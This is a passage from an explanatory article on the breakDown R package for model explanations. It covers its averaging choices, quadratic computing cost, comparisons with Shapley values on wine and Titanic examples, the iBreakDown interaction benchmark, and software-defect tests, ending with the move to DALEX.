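They argue that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging should depend on the purpose. In one test, they used a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's features to their means, starting with those that had the highest attributions. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal attributions. This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model removes exactly its marginal attribution. In a more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model on it and ranked the genes by attribution. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others.

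breakDown is meant to explain a model, so by this argument its estimator suits it better than its definition does. The paper's claim that the general method matches the linear formula for additive models also depends on the estimator. With correlated features, the claim is false under the definition. *RelShap* (2026) works through a linear model in which one feature determines the other: respecting that dependence moves half of the second feature's attribution to the first.

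In the white wine example, the +1.2 for residual sugar and the −1.0 for density largely describe one fact about the wine, because sugar makes wine denser. Both numbers are correct for the model, which treats the two measurements separately. But this doesn't mean a winemaker could add sugar and gain 1.2 points, since the density would rise too.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Few wines, if any, share the fifth wine's exact alcohol, acidity and sulphates, so an analyst soon runs out of wines to average and has to assume something about the features' joint distribution. Chen and colleagues assumed it was multivariate normal. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to marginal averaging, even though it can exaggerate the importance of correlated features.

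### Computing cost

Step-up tries 11 measurements at the first step, ten at the second, and so on, which makes 66 averages for the fifth wine. With $p$ features, either search needs

$$p + (p-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}$$

averages, and each of them takes one prediction for every row of the data. A model with 100 features needs 5,050 averages.

The running time of breakDown's search grows linearly with the number of rows but with the square of the number of features, $p$. Staniak and Biecek write that the package computes additive explanations "in linear time", which is true of the formula for linear models. The group soon acknowledged the quadratic growth. R-bloggers' *iBreakDown* (2019), a repost of the group's April 2019 announcement of a successor package, advertises a running time proportional to $p$ "instead of O(p^2)", and ModelOriented repeats the comparison on the successor's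 website.

breakDown gained a faster method of its own in version 0.2.0, which R-universe dates to 5 April 2020. The new function, `break_down`, first measures how far each feature moves the average by itself. It sorts the features by the size of that effect and then fixes them in the resulting order. This takes about $2p$ averages, or 22 for the wine and 200 for a model with 100 features. A feature with a large positive effect, as citric acid may have, no longer has to wait for all the negative ones. In exchange, `break_down` never revises the order in light of what it has already fixed.

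By default the function also checks pairs of features for interactions, which brings the amount of computation back to the order of $p^2$. Users can get the fast version by setting `check_interactions = FALSE`. The older `broken` function still runs the greedy searches. According to the change log *iBreakDown 2.0.1*, the successor began as a copy of breakDown 0.2.0 and dropped those searches. The successor reached CRAN a year before breakDown 0.2.0 did, so the group must have had a development version of 0.2.0 by early 2019.

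### The package in 2026

breakDown still works, but its development has stopped. Biecek, who maintains it, published the current version, 0.2.2, on CRAN on 11 March 2024, and the last activity in Biecek's repository dates from the following day. In September 2026 the package failed one of CRAN's 13 automatic checks for a few days, and from 9 September it passed all 13 again. Users downloaded it from CRAN about 7,100 times in the year to October 2026. Its front page directs all new features to iBreakDown, and the only CRAN package that depends on breakDown is live.

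## How far the explanations can be trusted, and what replaced them

breakDown follows a single order, while Shapley values average over all of them. Staniak and Biecek ran both methods on the fifth wine, using the R package iml for the Shapley values, and the comparison gives an idea of how much the choice of order matters.

| Measurement | Break Down (step-up) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | −0.32 | −0.31 |
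| Volatile acidity | −0.19 | −0.23 |
| Sulphates | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| Citric acid | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Fixed acidity | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| pH | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Density | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Residual sugar | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Chlorides | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Total sulfur dioxide | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free sulfur dioxide | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The methods agree on alcohol, which has the largest effect. But the effect of sulphates is almost three times as large in the Shapley values, and the effect of fixed acidity changes sign.

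Sampling error probably explains part of the difference. The Shapley values should add up to −0.581, the gap between the prediction and the baseline, but the printed values add up to −0.70. Rounding explains at most 0.055 of that discrepancy. iml estimates the values from a random sample of orders, and the printed code uses the default sample size. The two results for fixed acidity are only 0.08 apart, so a larger sample might have removed the conflict.

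Staniak and Biecek cite this table to show that the two methods give "nearly identical results for linear models", but the model is a support vector machine. With a linear model, the order has no effect, and the results would match exactly apart from sampling error. The table better supports the rest of their sentence, which warns that for more complex models the contributions can differ greatly and even have opposite signs. They also warn that none of the four methods in their paper will work well for a model with strong interactions, because all four divide the prediction into separate effects.

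### One boy on the Titanic

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) followed up that warning in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*. They trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class, then explained its prediction for a two-year-old boy in second class. His predicted chance of survival was 96.4%, about 56 percentage points above the forest's average prediction.

| Method | Age | Sex | Class |
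|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |

As in the textbook's Titanic figures, second class lowers the boy's chance of survival if class is fixed before age, here by 7 points, and raises it if class is fixed after age, here by 48. Gosiewska and Biecek suggest that this is because most second-class passengers were adults, so until age is fixed, second class mainly indicates men, who had poor chances. Most children travelled in third class, so once age is fixed, second class is a large advantage.

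In unrounded figures, once sex is fixed, fixing age alone adds 26.6 points and fixing class alone subtracts 6.6, for a total of 20.0. Fixing both adds 74.6. The remaining 54.6 points come from the interaction between age and class, and in either order they all go to whichever feature is fixed last.

LIME's row is weaker evidence of disagreement. Its signs are the opposite of SHAP's for all three features, and it implies that being male helped the boy survive. All the signs would agree if LIME's numbers described the chance of dying, so swapped outcomes seem a more likely cause of the reversed signs than an interaction.

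### Measuring the effect of order

Gosiewska and Biecek also prove that a feature's Shapley value is the average of its Break Down contributions over all possible orders of the features. This follows from the Shapley formula, which weights each set $S$ by the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before the feature being explained.

They use this result to measure how much an explanation depends on the order of the features. They draw random orders and compute a Break Down explanation for each. The mean of a feature's parts across these orders estimates its Shapley value. They call the interquartile range of the parts, which covers the middle half, the uncertainty of the explanation. Their Titanic plot uses 100 such explanations.

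"Uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name for this range, which measures how strongly a feature interacts with the others. Unlike a standard error, it does not shrink towards zero as the user draws more orders, and it is zero for every additive model, even one trained on far too little data. A wide range is still a useful warning about a Shapley value, because it means that the value averages very different numbers. SHAP's 0.24 for second class, for example, is an average that includes both the −0.07 and the 0.48.

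### How iBreakDown groups features

Looking through many orders soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore developed iBreakDown, which searches for interacting pairs and shows each pair as one bar. With $v(S)$ again standing for the average prediction when the features in $S$ are fixed, the method computes

$$\Delta_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

$$\Delta^I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

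The first number is the effect of fixing feature $i$ alone. The second is the effect of fixing $i$ and $j$ together, minus their separate effects. iBreakDown puts all these numbers in one list, sorted by absolute size, and works down it, accepting a feature or pair only if it contains no feature already accepted. It then fixes the accepted features and pairs in that order and records the change in the average prediction at each step, as breakDown does.

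For the boy on the Titanic, iBreakDown groups age with class and gives the pair 53.5 points. The parts still have to add up to about 55.6, which leaves roughly +2 for sex, compared with −19 in both earlier explanations. The grouping removes the contradiction about second class, but the part for sex still depends on what comes before it.

iBreakDown accepts a pair of features only if their interaction is larger than both separate effects, because otherwise it will already have used one of the features. In the earlier example with the model $x_1 x_2$, the interaction and both separate effects all equal 0.25, so whether the user sees an interaction depends on how the software breaks ties. The method also looks only at pairs, although Gosiewska and Biecek note that it could be extended to larger groups. A pair's bar combines the separate effects with the interaction, which they list as something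 to improve.

Checking all 55 pairs of the wine's 11 measurements would bring the total to as many as 77 averages, compared with 66 for the old greedy search.

### How common are interactions?

Gosiewska and Biecek tested iBreakDown on 28 data sets from OpenML, a public collection. Each data set posed a yes-or-no classification problem, had fewer than 100 features and had no missing values. They trained four models on each data set: a random forest and three gradient boosting models, which add up the outputs of many small trees. The boosting models had maximum tree depths of 1, 2 and 3. A tree of depth 1 splits on only one feature, so a sum of such trees is an additive model. Trees of depth 2 allow interactions between two features, and trees of depth 3 allow interactions among three. Explaining 50 cases per model and data set gave 5,600 explanations.

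The final text of *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* reports that about 71% of explanations have interactions, but its tables add up to about half that.

| Model | Explanations with an interaction | Share of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, depth 1 (additive) | 205 | 15% |
| Boosting, depth 2 | 466 | 33% |
| Boosting, depth 3 | 650 | 46% |
| Random forest | 715 | 51% |

The tables contradict the conclusion that iBreakDown found interactions in the majority of explanations. It found them in 2,036 of 5,600, or 36%, and in 1,831 of 4,200, or 44%, when the additive model is excluded. The 71% may refer to something else, such as the share of model and data set combinations in which at least one explanation contained an interaction, but that share is 73% (82 of 112).

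Additive explanations may still be misleading for the other 64%, because iBreakDown's strict rule leaves out interactions that are smaller than the separate effects. On the artificial data set monks-problems-2, models that allowed interactions predicted clearly better than the additive model. Gosiewska and Biecek write that every explanation of those models contained an interaction, but their table shows none in 32 of the 50 explanations of the depth-2 model. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much an additive explanation would have misled anyone where iBreakDown did find an interaction.

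### Why did additive models show interactions?

An additive model should not show any interactions, yet 205 of its explanations contain at least one. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these interactions to correlations in the data, but their algorithm rules this out. Suppose the model is a sum of separate effects $g_k$, and let $\bar{g}_k$ be the average of $g_k$ over the data. The terms for all features other than $i$ and $j$ cancel, which leaves

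$$\Delta^I_{ij} = (g_i^* + g_j^*) - (g_i^* + \bar{g}_j) - (\bar{g}_i + g_j^*) + (\bar{g}_i + \bar{g}_j) = 0$$

where $g_i^*$ is the effect of feature $i$ at its value in the case being explained. The result is zero whether or not the features are correlated. Correlations could matter only with conditional averages, and the printed algorithm uses marginal ones.

A more plausible cause is the scale. A boosted classifier usually adds up its trees' outputs in log-odds, then converts the sum to a probability along an S-shaped curve. A model can therefore be additive in log-odds and still have interactions in probability. For example, two independent risk factors might each be present in 10% of cases, with log-odds of −6 when neither is present. If each factor adds 4, there is no interaction in log-odds. The average predicted probability is 3.2%. It rises to 19.5% with one factor fixed as present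 and to 88.1% with both. Each factor alone adds 16 percentage points and the interaction adds 52, so iBreakDown would group them.

The benchmark probably explained probabilities, as the Titanic example does and as Staniak and Biecek recommend for classifiers. The manual for the group's DALEX toolbox, Biecek's *moDel Agnostic Language for Exploration and eXplanation* (2026), also describes a classifier's output as the probability of one class. A user can avoid the problem by supplying a prediction function that returns log-odds, but the parts are then harder to read.

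Even so, the scale can't easily explain the whole pattern. Four data sets account for 192 of the 205 cases. On a data set of spam emails, the additive model had at least four interactions in all 50 explanations, while the depth-2 model had none, though converting log-odds to probabilities should affect both models. Such a uniform result across 50 emails suggests an error in the calculation. For example, if a model ignores several features, their effects and interactions are all zero, and tiny rounding errors could put a pair ahead of the individual features in it.

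### Tests on software defects

The most detailed outside test comes from software engineering, where researchers train models to predict which files in a program contain bugs. In 2020, Jiarpakdee and colleagues used LIME and Break Down to explain such predictions. They judged both methods useful, and 65% of the participants in their case study agreed that the methods could explain why a model classified a file as defective in one version but not in the previous one.

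Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, reused the same data, which cover 32 releases of nine open-source Java projects. The models used 22 to 27 measurements of each file, such as its number of commits. Shin and colleagues changed how they trained the model, explained the same file again and compared the ten most important features in the two explanations, using only files that both models predicted to be defective. The table shows the average share of the ten features that the two explanations had in common.

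| What changed | LIME | Break Down |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the training data to balance defective and clean files | 61% | 71% |
| Type of model, compared with logistic regression | 56% | 64% |
| Earlier release used for training | 52% | 59% |
| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

Two lists of ten features drawn at random from 22 to 27 would share 37% to 45% of their features, so lists from models trained on different projects agreed only slightly more than chance. For models trained after resampling, Shin and colleagues also compared only the top five features. Break Down's lists shared 65% of these, which is better agreement than it looks because chance would give about 20%.

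They also measured how far features moved in the ranking. After resampling, the average for Break Down was 4.1 places. They interpret this as four features in ten having a different rank, but the measure is an average distance, and a feature missing from one of the lists is counted as moving ten places. Such features account for about 2.9 of the 4.1. Features in both lists moved an average of 1.7 places.

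Shin and colleagues conclude from these results that both methods are too unreliable for practical use. However, each comparison also changes the model. A logistic regression and a random forest may predict a defect in the same file for different reasons, in which case faithful explanations should differ too. They would have had to explain the same model repeatedly to isolate the instability of the method. Break Down would give the same explanation every time if the data and settings stayed the same, while LIME's can vary because it simulates new cases at random.

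The results matter more to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with the file. If several reasonable models lead to different explanations for the same prediction, no single explanation is a good guide to what to fix. Chen and colleagues drew this distinction between explaining a model and explaining the data, and Break Down explains only the model.

Shin and colleagues also compared explanations with actual bugs. They picked 90 correctly predicted files, ten from each project, and read the bug reports and the code changes that fixed the bugs. None of the explanations from either method identified the cause. One file had two bugs, a wrongly used variable and an incorrect condition, while its explanation listed features such as the number of commits. Shin and colleagues call the result "natural and expected", because the features describe only general statistics of the code. No method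 that attributes a prediction to those features could have named the faulty variable, so the test shows a limit of the models' inputs and is little evidence for or against Break Down itself.

### From breakDown to DALEX

iBreakDown took over from breakDown in 2019. It also puts the averaging result to use: according to its GitHub page, it estimates Shapley values by averaging Break Down explanations over random orders. The current version on CRAN, 2.1.2, dates from 1 December 2023.

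Most users now reach iBreakDown through other packages, especially DALEX. A user passes a model, its data and, if necessary, a prediction function to DALEX's `explain` function, which wraps them in a standard object. All of DALEX's tools work on that object, so the user can compare a random forest and a support vector machine with the same code. DALEX's change log, reproduced by the software security company Safety, lists the package's own Break Down function, `prediction_breakdown()`, as deprecated in favor of iBreakDown's functions for Break Down and Shapley values. According to Safety's *Dalex* page, version 2.5.1 added kernel SHAP, the estimation method based on the weighted regression that Lundberg and Lee derived from LIME.

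DALEX is still in active development. Biecek, Maksymiuk and Baniecki (2026) released version 2.5.4 of *DALEX* on CRAN on 15 July 2026. DALEX requires iBreakDown, and 18 other CRAN packages require DALEX, including localModel, the successor to live. breakDown and live list DALEX as an optional package.

The group also maintains a Python version, dalex. Its latest release, 1.8.0, came out on 20 January 2026. Pepy.tech lists more than 1.3 million total downloads for dalex. About 37,000 of them came in one 30-day period in 2026, though that figure includes automated downloads by software-testing systems.
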